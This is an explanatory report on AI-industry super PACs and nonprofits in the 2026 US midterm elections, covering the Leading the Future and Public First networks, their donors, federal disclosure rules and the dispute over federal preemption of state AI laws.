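# AI Super PACs in the 2026 US Midterm Elections

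## How the AI groups are organised and what they must disclose

AI super PACs are US political committees that raise large sums to influence AI policy and spend them on advertising for and against candidates. Before the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, two rival networks spent tens of millions of dollars on races for Congress. The larger network, Leading the Future, favours faster AI development under a single set of federal rules. Its biggest donors are technology investors and the president of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The other network, Public First, favours stronger safeguards and a continuing role for the states. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic has given $40 million to the nonprofit at the centre of Public First, on the condition that none of it be used to influence elections.

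### The policy at stake

The two networks disagree most about preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Several states have passed AI laws. In 2025, Republicans in Congress put a moratorium on state AI regulation into the budget bill that President Donald Trump was backing. According to the Brennan Center's *Money in Politics Roundup* (2025), the moratorium would have blocked state laws meant to prevent discrimination by AI systems, protect minors from manipulation or require transparency for consumers. The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, was the only senator who did not vote to remove it.

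Supporters of the moratorium signalled that they would try again, and by June 2026 Trump and congressional leaders were once more pushing legislation to stop states and localities from enforcing AI laws, according to Radio Free's *New Website Tracks AI Dark Money Campaign Spending* (2026). A preemption law needs majorities in both chambers, and the lopsided Senate vote of 2025 showed that supporters were far from having them. Leading the Future therefore had an interest in electing members who would vote for preemption. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reports that Public First Action, the nonprofit in the rival network, opposes federal efforts to override state AI rules, which gave it the opposite interest.

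### Two elections for each seat

A candidate for Congress usually has to win two elections. Voters choose each party's nominee in the primary, and the nominees face each other months later in the November general election. Some states add a runoff if no one wins enough of the primary vote. Many districts lean so heavily towards one party that its nominee is almost certain to win in November. In these safe seats the primary effectively decides who wins, so an outside group that wants to influence the result has to act before then. A contested race is one that independent raters judge either party could win in the general election.

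Primaries also draw fewer voters, so a small shift in votes can decide them. In North Carolina's heavily Democratic 4th district, Representative Valerie Foushee beat Nida Allam, a county commissioner, by 49.2 percent to 48.2 percent in the 2026 primary. Public First's Democratic arm had spent $1.6 million supporting Foushee.

### What a super PAC may and may not do

US law sets different limits on election money depending on who collects it, and a candidate's own committee faces the tightest limits. In the 2025-2026 cycle, an individual could give that committee up to $3,500 per election, or $7,000 across the primary and general elections, according to *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025), a summary by the law firm Covington. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) receives and publishes federal campaign finance reports.

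Companies may not give to candidates from their own funds, but they can set up a political action committee (PAC), pay its running costs and ask employees for voluntary gifts of up to $5,000 a year each. Anthropic registered one, AnthroPAC, in April 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates*, 2026). A PAC that has existed for six months, has at least 51 contributors and has given to at least five candidates may give each candidate up to $5,000 per election. Until then, the individual limit applies. These sums are small by the standards of the 2026 campaign.

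A super PAC may accept donations of any size but may not contribute to candidates or parties. Individuals, companies, unions and other committees can all give. Only foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks and federally chartered corporations cannot, according to the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*. These rules date from two 2010 court rulings, whose history the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* traces. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court let companies and unions spend their own money on election advertising, reasoning that spending independent of a candidate could not corrupt that candidate. An appeals court then held in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that the government could not limit donations to a committee that makes only independent expenditures.

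An independent expenditure is money spent, without coordinating with any campaign, on a message that expressly urges a vote for or against a named candidate. A super PAC may spend millions praising a candidate but may not plan the advertising with that candidate's staff, though enforcement of this rule is weak. *PACs, Super PACs and More*, a guide from Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter rules, describes illegal coordination as common and says the FEC has never fined a super PAC for working closely with a candidate. The FEC also lacked a quorum from May until at least October 2025.

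Each network also includes a 501(c)(4), a nonprofit "social welfare" organisation named after a section of the tax code. It can accept unlimited donations and need not disclose its donors publicly. It may do some election work, including giving to super PACs, but the IRS's *Political activity and social welfare* says this may not be its primary activity. Lawyers have often taken this to mean that political activity must account for less than half of its spending.

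An advertisement's wording affects whether it counts as political spending. Public First Action ran an advertisement saying that New Jersey needed leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asking viewers to call him and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". Because it did not directly tell anyone how to vote, it did not necessarily count as political activity under the tax rules. Totals for independent expenditures also generally exclude advertisements without an express call to vote, even if they help the politician they praise.

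### When the public finds out

The public can learn within a day or two that a super PAC has bought advertising, but may wait months to learn who paid for it. The deadlines below apply to a committee that files quarterly and come from the FEC's *24- and 48-Hour Reports of Independent Expenditures periods* and *2026 Quarterly reports*.

| Report | Period covered | Deadline | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
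| 48-hour report | Up to October 14 | 48 hours after the advertisement appears | Independent expenditures of $10,000 or more on a race |
| 24-hour report | October 15 to November 1 | 24 hours after the advertisement appears | Independent expenditures of $1,000 or more on a race |
| October quarterly | July 1 to September 30 | October 15 | Donors, transfers, all spending, cash in hand |
| Pre-general | October 1 to 14 | October 22 | The same |
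| Post-general | October 15 to November 23 | December 3 | The same |

The fast reports list the company paid, the amount, the date, the purpose and the candidate supported or opposed, but not the committee's donors. The FEC's *48-hour reports* guidance counts signed contracts as well as payments towards the threshold, and requires a new report for each further $10,000 spent on the same race. The committee lists the same spending again in its next periodic report, so adding the two sets together counts it twice.

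Committees disclose their donors and disbursements only in the periodic reports. Disbursements are all the payments a committee makes, including transfers to other committees. Committees may file monthly instead of quarterly, and quarterly filers must submit an extra report before a primary if they have unreported spending on it. But the pre-general report covered activity only through October 14, so a donor who gave to a super PAC the next day could stay unnamed until a month after the election. An advertisement that first ran on November 2, the day before the vote, required no 24-hour report.

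Some groups exploit this timetable by setting up a committee just before a vote. The Intercept's *Who's Spending in Your Congressional Election?* described three such "pop-up" super PACs in the Illinois primaries of March 2026, whose donors became public only after the voting. Two of them had received money from a super PAC affiliated with the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC. The AI groups were not using the technique then, but one came close to it when Building the Future, a new super PAC in the Leading the Future network, began advertising in mid-October. On December 1, *Building the Future*, a page in the campaign finance tracker of the AI publication Transformer, showed $2.51 million of independent expenditures, all for a single Senate candidate. It showed no receipts in the committee's available filings, which ran to September 30.

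### From donor to advertisement: Leading the Future

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave $12.5 million to the super PAC Leading the Future on August 22, 2025, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a project that tracks industry money in politics. Between August and December the committee reported receipts of $50.1 million to the FEC. Transformer's *Leading the Future* lists transfers from the committee of $5 million each to Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, and American Mission, its Republican arm, on December 15, 2025, and again on February 24, 2026. The parent committee had made no independent expenditures by early June, and its arms bought the advertising. Donations go into a common pool, so no one can trace Andreessen's money to a particular advertisement, but this was the main route from donors to advertising.

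The sums had grown by the eve of the election. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), a Bellingcat investigation, found that Leading the Future had disbursed about $52 million, including about $20 million to Think Big and another $20 million to American Mission. Transformer's *Think Big* gives a higher figure for the Democratic arm, $24.5 million by October 14, probably because it includes later filings. Adding Leading the Future's disbursements to its arms' spending would count the transfers twice.

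Some donors give directly to Leading the Future's affiliates instead of to the parent group. Ron Conway, a Democratic investor, has given only to Think Big, while Joe Lonsdale, a right-wing investor, has given to American Mission. Leading the Future has also sent $3 million to American Mission Florida, a state-level committee, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. The network's 501(c)(4), Build American AI, said in September that it had $50 million for campaigns in favour of data centres, according to *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026). It does not have to disclose where that money came from.

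The super PACs' donors are public, but it is hard to see who ultimately receives the money they spend. In May 2026 Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the FEC alleging that Think Big and American Mission were hiding how they spent their money. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports that each had paid more than 90 percent of its spending to a single Delaware corporation, for a combined total of over $10 million. The two corporations registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses. If they passed the money to advertising firms and other contractors, the super PACs' reports would not show which ones. The super PACs deny wrongdoing.

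### From donor to advertisement: Public First

Public First Action, the organisation at the centre of the Public First network, is a 501(c)(4), and a spokesman told The Intercept that it does not intend to disclose its donors. Their money becomes visible only when the nonprofit passes it to a super PAC, so voters can trace an advertisement's funding back to Public First Action but not to the original donors. By Koltai's count, Public First Action gave $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values PAC, which supports Republicans, and $1 million to the bipartisan Public First PAC.

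Public First PAC is a partial exception. It sent about $4 million to the Democratic arm and $300,000 to the Republican one, far more than the $1 million it had received from the nonprofit. The rest had to come from other contributors, whom a super PAC must report. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists several Anthropic employees among the network's named donors, including chief executive Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million in May 2026.

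In February 2026, Reuters and many other outlets reported that Anthropic's own first gift of $20 million was for backing candidates. Two months later, the company told Transformer that it had barred the use of the gift to influence federal elections, a restriction that neither Anthropic nor the recipient had previously disclosed. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that the company disclosed this only after Transformer's reporters asked about the ban on political contributions by government contractors. When Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million in July, it stated that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate.

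The restricted money can still affect how much the nonprofit may spend on elections. If political activity must stay below half of a 501(c)(4)'s spending, each dollar it spends on public education allows it to spend almost a dollar of other donors' money on elections. The same applies to Build American AI. Public First Action has transferred $24.3 million to its three super PACs, less than a third of the $80 million it said it had raised by the end of June (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). But the legal test depends on what the group spends, and the FEC's records don't include its total spending.

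Public First Action says that it did not establish the three super PACs, which it calls "aligned" but independent. Defending Our Values, one of the two party arms, listed the other, Jobs and Democracy PAC, in the field for connected organisations and affiliated committees on a registration form it filed with the FEC in August 2026. The FEC considers committees affiliated if the same people or organisation set up, finance, maintain or control them.

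### Why each network has two party arms

Both networks use a model that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, used earlier, and Leading the Future shares a strategist with Fairshake. Separate arms let donors support only one party, and let a network address each party's voters under a name they have no reason to distrust. Koltai found that Think Big praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, while American Mission promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future funded both advertisements. The Public First arms likewise supported a Republican and a Democrat in Texas, with messages about Trump to suit each audience. None of these four advertisements mentioned AI.

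Other AI money went to groups outside the two networks. Meta, the owner of Facebook, put tens of millions of dollars into its own committees for state races, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players*. Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) backed by White House adviser David Sacks, planned to choose whom to support by scoring lawmakers on their loyalty to Trump's AI agenda.

In late October 2026, news organisations published differing counts of what the AI groups had spent. Sledge (2026) published one of these counts in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* on October 29, five days before the vote.

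## The case for faster development and one federal rulebook

The political strategists Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto run Leading the Future. Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a digital firm that works for Republicans, and Vlasto was press secretary to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer. When they launched the network in August 2025, they promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation, enable China to gain global AI superiority" or keep AI's benefits from the public. They also promised to oppose the people who support such policies. Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025) reprints the announcement.

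### What the group argues

The argument for one federal rulebook begins with reach: a company that puts a chatbot online has customers in every state on the same day. If the states set different rules on testing, disclosure or liability, the company must either meet each state's rules separately or apply the strictest ones everywhere. Meeting them separately adds legal work with every new law. Applying the strictest ones everywhere in effect lets the legislature of one large state decide for all the others. State legislators introduced well over a thousand AI bills in 2025, according to The Next Web's *AI companies are spending hundreds of millions on the midterms* (2026). That number suggests the scale of regulation the industry fears, though a bill may never become law.

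Jesse Hunt, the group's spokesman, told Jenkins (2026) in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that a national framework could offer protections while fostering innovation, and that it is "very difficult to maintain all of those things" state by state. Vlasto said in CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) that Congress should act "now and urgently, because it is still the early innings of the technology".

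Competition with China makes delay look riskier. If American developers lose months to compliance, Chinese developers can use that time to catch up, and the leading country stands to gain wealth and security. Some of the group's candidates make the same argument about electricity. Jace Yarbrough, a Republican nominee for Congress, told The Texas Tribune, "If we tie our own hands on energy, then that gives China the advantage."

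The case for one federal rulebook leaves room for regulation. Vlasto told CNBC that the group wants a "broad, national, consistent framework for regulation governing AI". In a statement to Axios, he and Moffatt said they would back candidates committed to a framework that "protects the safety of users, families, and communities". A voter who wants strict rules could support such a framework, because a federal law would also cover people in states that have passed no AI rules. Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who heads Public First Action, told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Washington adopted a comprehensive federal approach. He and Vlasto therefore disagree largely about what a federal law must contain before it displaces state laws.

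### Who pays

Four people gave $75 million of the $80.8 million that the network's super PACs have disclosed receiving, according to Citation Needed. They are the two founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife, Anna.

| Donor | Connection | Total given | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | Co-founder, Andreessen Horowitz | $25 million | August 22, 2025; February 11, 2026 |
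| Ben Horowitz | Co-founder, Andreessen Horowitz | $25 million | August 22, 2025; February 11, 2026 |
| Greg Brockman | President, OpenAI | $12.5 million | September 12, 2025 |
| Anna Brockman | Married to Greg Brockman | $12.5 million | September 12, 2025 |
| Ron Conway | Founder, SV Angel | $500,000 | October 21, 2025 |

These are all personal gifts, though news reports often credit the firm instead. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that the super PAC took $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz, which is exactly what the two founders gave in their own names. Citation Needed's total for the firm appears to be the same money grouped by employer. The launch announcement does list the firm as a supporter, alongside the AI search company Perplexity and Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the data analysis company Palantir. Lonsdale's money went to American Mission,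 which has raised only $250,000 from outside the network, so his gift was at most that amount.

Leading the Future has usually quoted higher totals than its filings support. It told CNBC that it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found $50.8 million in the filings for that year. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that the super PAC's receipts had reached $75.8 million by June 30, 2026. Unpaid pledges may explain part of the gap, since Leading the Future had said the Brockmans would give $50 million and they gave half. Money for Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, might explain more, but outsiders cannot check this.

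Brockman has presented the couple's gifts as serving the national interest, writing in a post quoted by Business Insider (2026) that the country must "work closely with builders, researchers, and entrepreneurs to ensure AI is developed responsibly". The main donors also have a commercial interest in the rules. Brockman helps run a company the rules would bind, and Andreessen Horowitz has invested in it.

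In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (June 1, 2026), OpenAI says it has given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign. It describes the Brockmans' involvement in Leading the Future as personal, and says it does not direct the group or have any view into its operations.

Nathan Leamer, who directs Build American AI, part of the network, has described the relationship differently. He wrote in text messages that OpenAI was one of four entities funding the project and that "the corporate funders all have a say". Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* published the messages and reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had advised on creating the network. People in AI policy circles believed that Lehane had picked Vlasto to help lead it, and neither organisation denied this when asked. Hunt replied that no part of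 the network had ever received money from OpenAI, and OpenAI said Lehane had no current involvement.

Leamer may have been counting Brockman's gift as OpenAI's. The super PACs' disclosures are consistent with the company's account, since the large gifts came from the Brockmans personally. But the disclosures do not cover the nonprofit and cannot show how much influence OpenAI had when Lehane was advising.

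### How the money is meant to work

Part of the group's strategy depends on unspent money. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reported that the super PAC had more than $51 million on hand in April 2026. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reported that it still had $31.5 million at the end of June, after sending $10 million to each of its party arms. Politicians can read these balances in FEC filings, so a legislator considering sponsoring an AI bill knows roughly what the group could spend in the next primary. Ian Vandewalker, a specialist in money in politics at the Brennan Center, told The Texas Tribune that policymakers "may be afraid of making them angry by going against them".

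The group spends most of its money on candidates who already agree with it. In Texas, American Mission concentrated on seats that retirements and new district lines had left open. It spent about $747,000 supporting Chris Gober, an Austin lawyer, and paid for nearly half of all the advertising on his side in the primary. In the Lubbock area, it stayed out of the first round, in which Tom Sell won 40 percent of the vote, more than double any rival's share. It then spent about $579,000 in the opening weeks of the runoff. Brian Roberts, a government professor at the University of Texas at Austin, described the aim as electing "kindred spirits" who will vote predictably. Hunt calls them a "deep bench of pro-innovation champions".

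The group needs such allies in both parties. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so an AI law would almost certainly require a bipartisan compromise. Citation Needed counts $18.8 million spent supporting Republicans and $10.3 million supporting Democrats, across 50 races.

By the same count, the group also spent $8.2 million attacking candidates, all of it against Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who sponsored an AI safety law and then lost a Democratic primary for Congress. Molly White, the researcher behind the Citation Needed tracker, explained the reasoning in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. White said one junior member would have little effect on AI legislation, but the winning side could use the result "as sort of a threat towards other candidates".

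### The Fairshake precedent

Fairshake, the crypto super PAC, had already tried this approach. In 2024 it spent about $200 million and supported friendly candidates in both parties, according to CNBC. It also opposed prominent Democrats the industry considered hostile, including Katie Porter in California and Sherrod Brown in Ohio, who both lost their Senate races. Congress later passed a law on stablecoins, digital tokens that usually track the value of a currency such as the dollar, and made progress on a broader bill that the large crypto companies wanted.

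Sludge (2025) pointed out that Leading the Future planned the same combination of federal and state super PACs and nonprofits as Fairshake. Vlasto, the strategist for both groups, had been a Fairshake spokesman. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) also treats crypto as the model for the AI donors. But Fairshake's record is hard to interpret, because if a group backs likely winners who already share its views, many of them will take office and vote its way even if its advertising changed nothing.

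The AI groups also face an organised rival, which Fairshake did not. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, and three other AI-focused groups spent nearly $19 million supporting him, according to Jenkins. Bores still lost, but the next candidate Leading the Future attacks can hope for similar help, which makes the threat less frightening. In June 2026, two Democratic operatives founded Guardrails Alliance to counter Leading the Future. Some of its money comes from the main donors' own circles. Seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000, and John O'Farrell, a former general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, has also contributed.

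Public opinion is another difference between AI and crypto. An industry can win favourable rules more easily when few voters are paying attention, but Bores told Jenkins that AI, unlike crypto, is a "broad issue" that affects virtually everyone. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area.

### Other groups on the same side

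Innovation Council Action pledged the most money but spent the least. The nonprofit, led by former White House deputy chief of staff Taylor Budowich, launched in March 2026 and pledged to spend $100 million on the midterms. Leading the Future's support for Democrats had displeased the White House, and the new group looked like a way to back only Trump's allies.

In June, Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no election spending by the group in federal or state records. A related PAC had closed at the end of April, but a spokesperson said the group's spending plans had never depended on it. Three days after the election, Hashim (2026) reported in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* that the money had never materialised and that the PAC had raised and spent nothing. A nonprofit can pay for general advocacy without reporting it to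 the FEC, but advertisements urging a vote in federal races or donations to a federal PAC would have left a record.

Meta spent heavily, mostly on state politics. Brian Rice, its vice president of public policy, complained of a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations" when the company announced the American Technology Excellence Project, according to Quartz. Meta wants friendlier lawmakers writing state laws, whereas Leading the Future mainly wants Congress to override those laws.

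Meta committed $65 million to four super PACs: $45 million went to the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million to a California committee. The other two are Forge the Future Project, which backs Republicans, and Making Our Tomorrow, which backs Democrats. The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* reported that the spending would begin in Texas and Illinois.

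Meta later took back more than a third of the money. *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the national committee refunded $22 million in July and August and the California committee refunded $3 million. That left at most $40 million of the original sum for elections. The committees' spending included more than $1.2 million on state-level primaries in Texas and about $1.2 million to support Xavier Becerra, the Democratic nominee for governor of California.

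Meta and Google also supplied most of the money for California Leads, which spent $17 million backing moderate Democrats for the state legislature (Wolffe, 2026, *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires' spending in down-ballot races*). Some of that money may have passed through Meta's own California committee, so adding the two committees' totals could count the same dollars twice. Another committee, Grow California, spent $24 million with a similar aim. One of its two main funders, the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, also launched a super PAC that spent nearly $2 million supporting Bores, so his gifts did not follow the division between the two national networks.

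### Do state laws slow development?

Politicians and companies on this side describe the harm from state laws with more confidence than their evidence supports. In an early advertisement described by Michigan Public, Leading the Future's network attacked the RAISE Act, the New York law that Bores sponsored, and warned that a "chaotic patchwork" of such laws would "crush innovation". Steve Scalise, the Republican House majority leader, told CNBC that state laws are "hurting innovation". In their remarks to reporters, Scalise, Vlasto, Hunt and Rice gave no figure for compliance costs and named no product that a state law had delayed.

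The industry has meanwhile grown fast. Campaign Legal Center cites revenue of about $41 billion for the American AI market in 2025 and, by some measures, more than $100 billion already in 2026. State laws have not stopped this growth, but no one can observe how fast the industry would have grown without them. Some of the most important laws are also too new to have had much effect. Governor Kathy Hochul, for example, signed New York's RAISE Act only in December 2025.

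OpenAI's endorsement of an Illinois AI bill, SB 315, also weakens the argument. The company suggested that the bill, together with the RAISE Act and California's SB 53, could serve as a model for federal law, an approach Lehane calls "reverse federalism". If the large states adopt similar laws, a developer can comply with them using much the same procedures, and the patchwork shrinks. That helps with rules for the most advanced models, but it does less for a small company that must follow separate state laws on discrimination, children's safety and consumer disclosure. The case for a single rulebook is probably strongest there.

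The China argument holds only if state rules would slow American developers enough to matter in the race, and the group's leaders offer no estimate of the delay. Their opponents also want to beat China. Colin Allred, a Texas Democrat whom Public First's Democratic arm supported, favours export controls on advanced chips to win the race, along with a federal framework that leaves state laws in place. Nicole Alvarez, an analyst at the progressive Center for American Progress, told Michigan Public that undermining public trust would make people hesitant to use AI, which would also hold the country back.

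Defenders of state laws add that Congress has not written rules to replace them. They argue that states can put safeguards in place faster than a gridlocked Congress. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, sees interest in federal standards but "little energy" going into writing them before the midterms. In a framework sent to Congress in early 2026, the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, told CNBC that members of both parties disapprove of "preempting with nothing".

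### The guardrails and the candidates

Leading the Future has moved towards accepting some state safeguards. In 2025 it and Build American AI ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption. By mid-2026 Build American AI had endorsed SB 315 and Leading the Future had endorsed the RAISE Act. Hochul had persuaded legislators to soften the RAISE Act's reporting requirements and penalties, leaving it weaker than the version Bores had pushed for. That explains how the group could support the law and still spend $8 million against its sponsor. The endorsement fits less well with the argument against a patchwork of state laws, although the changes did bring New York's rules closer to California's. Transformer noted that the endorsements followed OpenAI's change of position. Another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz had opposed both measures.

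The group's candidates disagree about how much regulation AI needs. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the group had endorsed three Democrats who all said AI needed regulating, for reasons including privacy and jobs. In Texas it supported Jessica Steinmann, a Republican who promised on her website to cut regulations so that the United States could dominate China in AI. Vlasto's "strong and smart" national framework is broad enough to cover both positions, so the endorsements show little about which guardrails the group would accept. It has also endorsed 18 Republican candidates for state legislatures, and Moffatt said that states "play a critical role in getting this right".

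The safeguards groups have a similar problem. Public First's Republican arm supported Alex Mealer in Texas, who wants uniform national regulations and promised to help enact Trump's AI framework, which would override many state laws. Both networks backed Republican Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. Leading the Future pledged $5 million, while Public First ran advertisements citing his apparent opposition to federal preemption.

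## The case for stronger safeguards and state powers

Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded Public First Action in November 2025, three months after Leading the Future's launch. Carson said in a statement that the failed attempts to override state laws that year had "mobilized people and groups across the country" (Washington Examiner, *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole*). Stewart argued that government had acted too late on earlier technologies, saying, "The stakes are enormous, and we can't afford to make the same missteps" (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*, 2026).

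### Rules, and who should write them

The group's case begins with public opinion. When Anthropic (2026) announced its first gift in February, it cited polling in which 69 percent of Americans thought the government was "not doing enough to regulate the use of AI". *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80 percent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. The Gallup result is more useful because respondents had to weigh rules against slower development. Neither figure shows whether people want the federal government or the states to write the rules.

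The argument for state powers rests on the absence of a federal law. In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Anthropic pointed out in February that AI models went from simple chatbots in 2023 to agents that complete complex tasks in 2026. At that pace, the moratorium would have stopped states from responding to several generations of the technology, without requiring Congress to respond instead. State laws also give companies a reason to negotiate. A developer that has to follow several of them may accept stricter terms to get a single federal law, but it would lose that reason if Congress removed the state laws first.

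Carson accepts preemption of state rules as part of a comprehensive federal law, so Public First Action does not oppose it in every case. Anthropic similarly said that it and the group both support a robust federal framework and oppose preemption "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards". Their other shared priorities are export controls on AI chips, targeted rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks, and transparency about how developers of the most advanced models manage risks.

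By July, Anthropic was arguing that transparency alone was no longer enough, and that governments should be able to verify companies' safety claims, impose civil penalties and "slow or block the deployment" of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. It cited its own Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic chose to release the model only to selected cyber defenders, but no law would have required a competitor with a similar model to do the same.

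### A counterweight to industry money

A legislator who sponsors an AI safety bill may face an expensive attack in the next primary, and Public First Action promises to counter that spending with its own. "No elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards," Carson said in a press release quoted by Axios. According to Transformer, he has always conceded that his group has a fraction of Leading the Future's funds, but says it needs less because the public agrees with it.

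The super PACs' filings make the funding gap look wider than it was. At the end of June, the three Public First super PACs held about $2 million in total, according to balances Axios reported, while Leading the Future held $31.5 million. But most of Public First's money goes first to the nonprofit, whose balance is not public. In Alex Bores's race, AI groups that favor stronger safeguards outspent Leading the Future.

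Public First offers this support to both parties. In July 2026 it announced a $15 million project for Republicans who had backed guardrails, starting with more than $7 million of advertising. Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* lists Representative Byron Donalds and Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody as beneficiaries. Earlier advertisements thanked the Democrats Nikki Budzinski and Josh Gottheimer and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn for their records on AI, according to ABC News' *The AI industry is all in for the 2026 midterms* (2026).

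Carson also says that the political risk now lies in ignoring the public's demand for safeguards. But the network's advertisements for a Republican and a Democrat in Texas focused on Trump and left out AI, which suggests that their makers expected other subjects to win more votes.

### Who pays

| Source | Amount | Recipient | Use in elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $40 million, in February and July 2026 | Public First Action | Barred by the company's condition |
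| Unnamed donors | Roughly $60 million by June 30 | Public First Action | Allowed within the tax limit, unless a donor forbade it |
| Dario Amodei | $1 million, on May 4 | Public First PAC | Allowed |
| Five other Anthropic employees | $2.15 million, in June | Public First PAC | Allowed |
| Employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | $255,000, in June | Public First PAC | Allowed |

The $60 million is an estimate, calculated by subtracting Anthropic's first $20 million from the $80 million that the group said it had raised by the end of June. The estimate may include some gifts that went directly to the super PACs. Carson told CNBC that employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X had given to the group.

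The gifts to the super PAC are easier to check. Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists eight donors who gave $3.41 million between April and June. Anthropic employees gave more than 90 percent of it, including $999,900 from Peter Lofgren, a member of the technical staff. One engineer at Google DeepMind gave $250,000, and the OpenAI contribution was a single gift of $5,000. In the same quarter, the committee passed $3.3 million to the network's Democratic arm, which was then spending heavily for Bores.

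Amodei's gift did not carry the restriction on Anthropic's. Federal law bars government contractors, but not their employees, from giving to political committees, so the chief executive could pay for election advertising that his company could not. OpenAI makes the same distinction between itself and its president, Greg Brockman, whose gifts were much larger. In both cases the money is legally personal, and the donor helps run a company that the rules would apply to.

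The largest group of donors remains anonymous. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated in the spring of 2026 that the nonprofit had given super PACs at least $5.5 million from donors other than Anthropic. By November the transfers had reached $24.3 million. If the nonprofit kept to Anthropic's condition, all of that money came from donors whose names voters cannot find.

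Transformer called this ironic for a group that lists accountability and transparency as its top AI issue. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who openly gave $500,000, told Transformer that routing money through a nonprofit "seems pretty standard". Leading the Future also has a nonprofit with undisclosed donors, Build American AI, but its election spending is more transparent on this point because its super PACs get their money from donors they name.

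### Does the condition on Anthropic's money matter?

The condition has a clear legal purpose, because a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million, awarded in July 2025, brought Anthropic under the ban on political contributions by contractors. Craig Holman, a lobbyist for the watchdog Public Citizen, told the Washington Examiner that earmarking a gift to a nonprofit for its super PAC would still break the law, but that the FEC tends to "look the other way". Penalties can also be small. The FEC fined another contractor, the Hamilton Company, $56,000 over a $300,000 donation. Transformer reported that Perplexity, also a contractor, gave the other network, Leading the Future, $100,000 through a technically separate entity.

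Anthropic's April statement of the condition covered only federal elections, while its July statement added state and local races. The broader wording became relevant a month later in Delaware. *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG* (Baker, 2026) reported that Public First Action gave $525,000 to a group called the Statehouse Fund, which launched a $500,000 campaign for Attorney General Kathleen Jennings in the Democratic primary.

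When Baker asked Anthropic about its donations, a spokeswoman said the money paid for educational and policy work and could not go towards election campaigns. Dwayne Bensing, who was running against Jennings, was sceptical and asked why the company had not chosen a 501(c)(3), a type of charity that may not take part in campaigns. One possible reason is that charities may do only limited lobbying, while a 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit. But Anthropic could also have chosen a 501(c)(4) that did not fund super PACs.

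Bensing's objection applies to any restricted gift. Suppose a nonprofit has $10 million and plans to spend half on public education and half on elections. A company then gives it $5 million for education only. The nonprofit can spend the new money on education and move $5 million from other donors to elections, which doubles its election budget while keeping its promise to the company. If it instead spends $10 million on education, its election budget stays at $5 million. An outsider would need to know what the nonprofit had planned before the gift to tell these cases apart.

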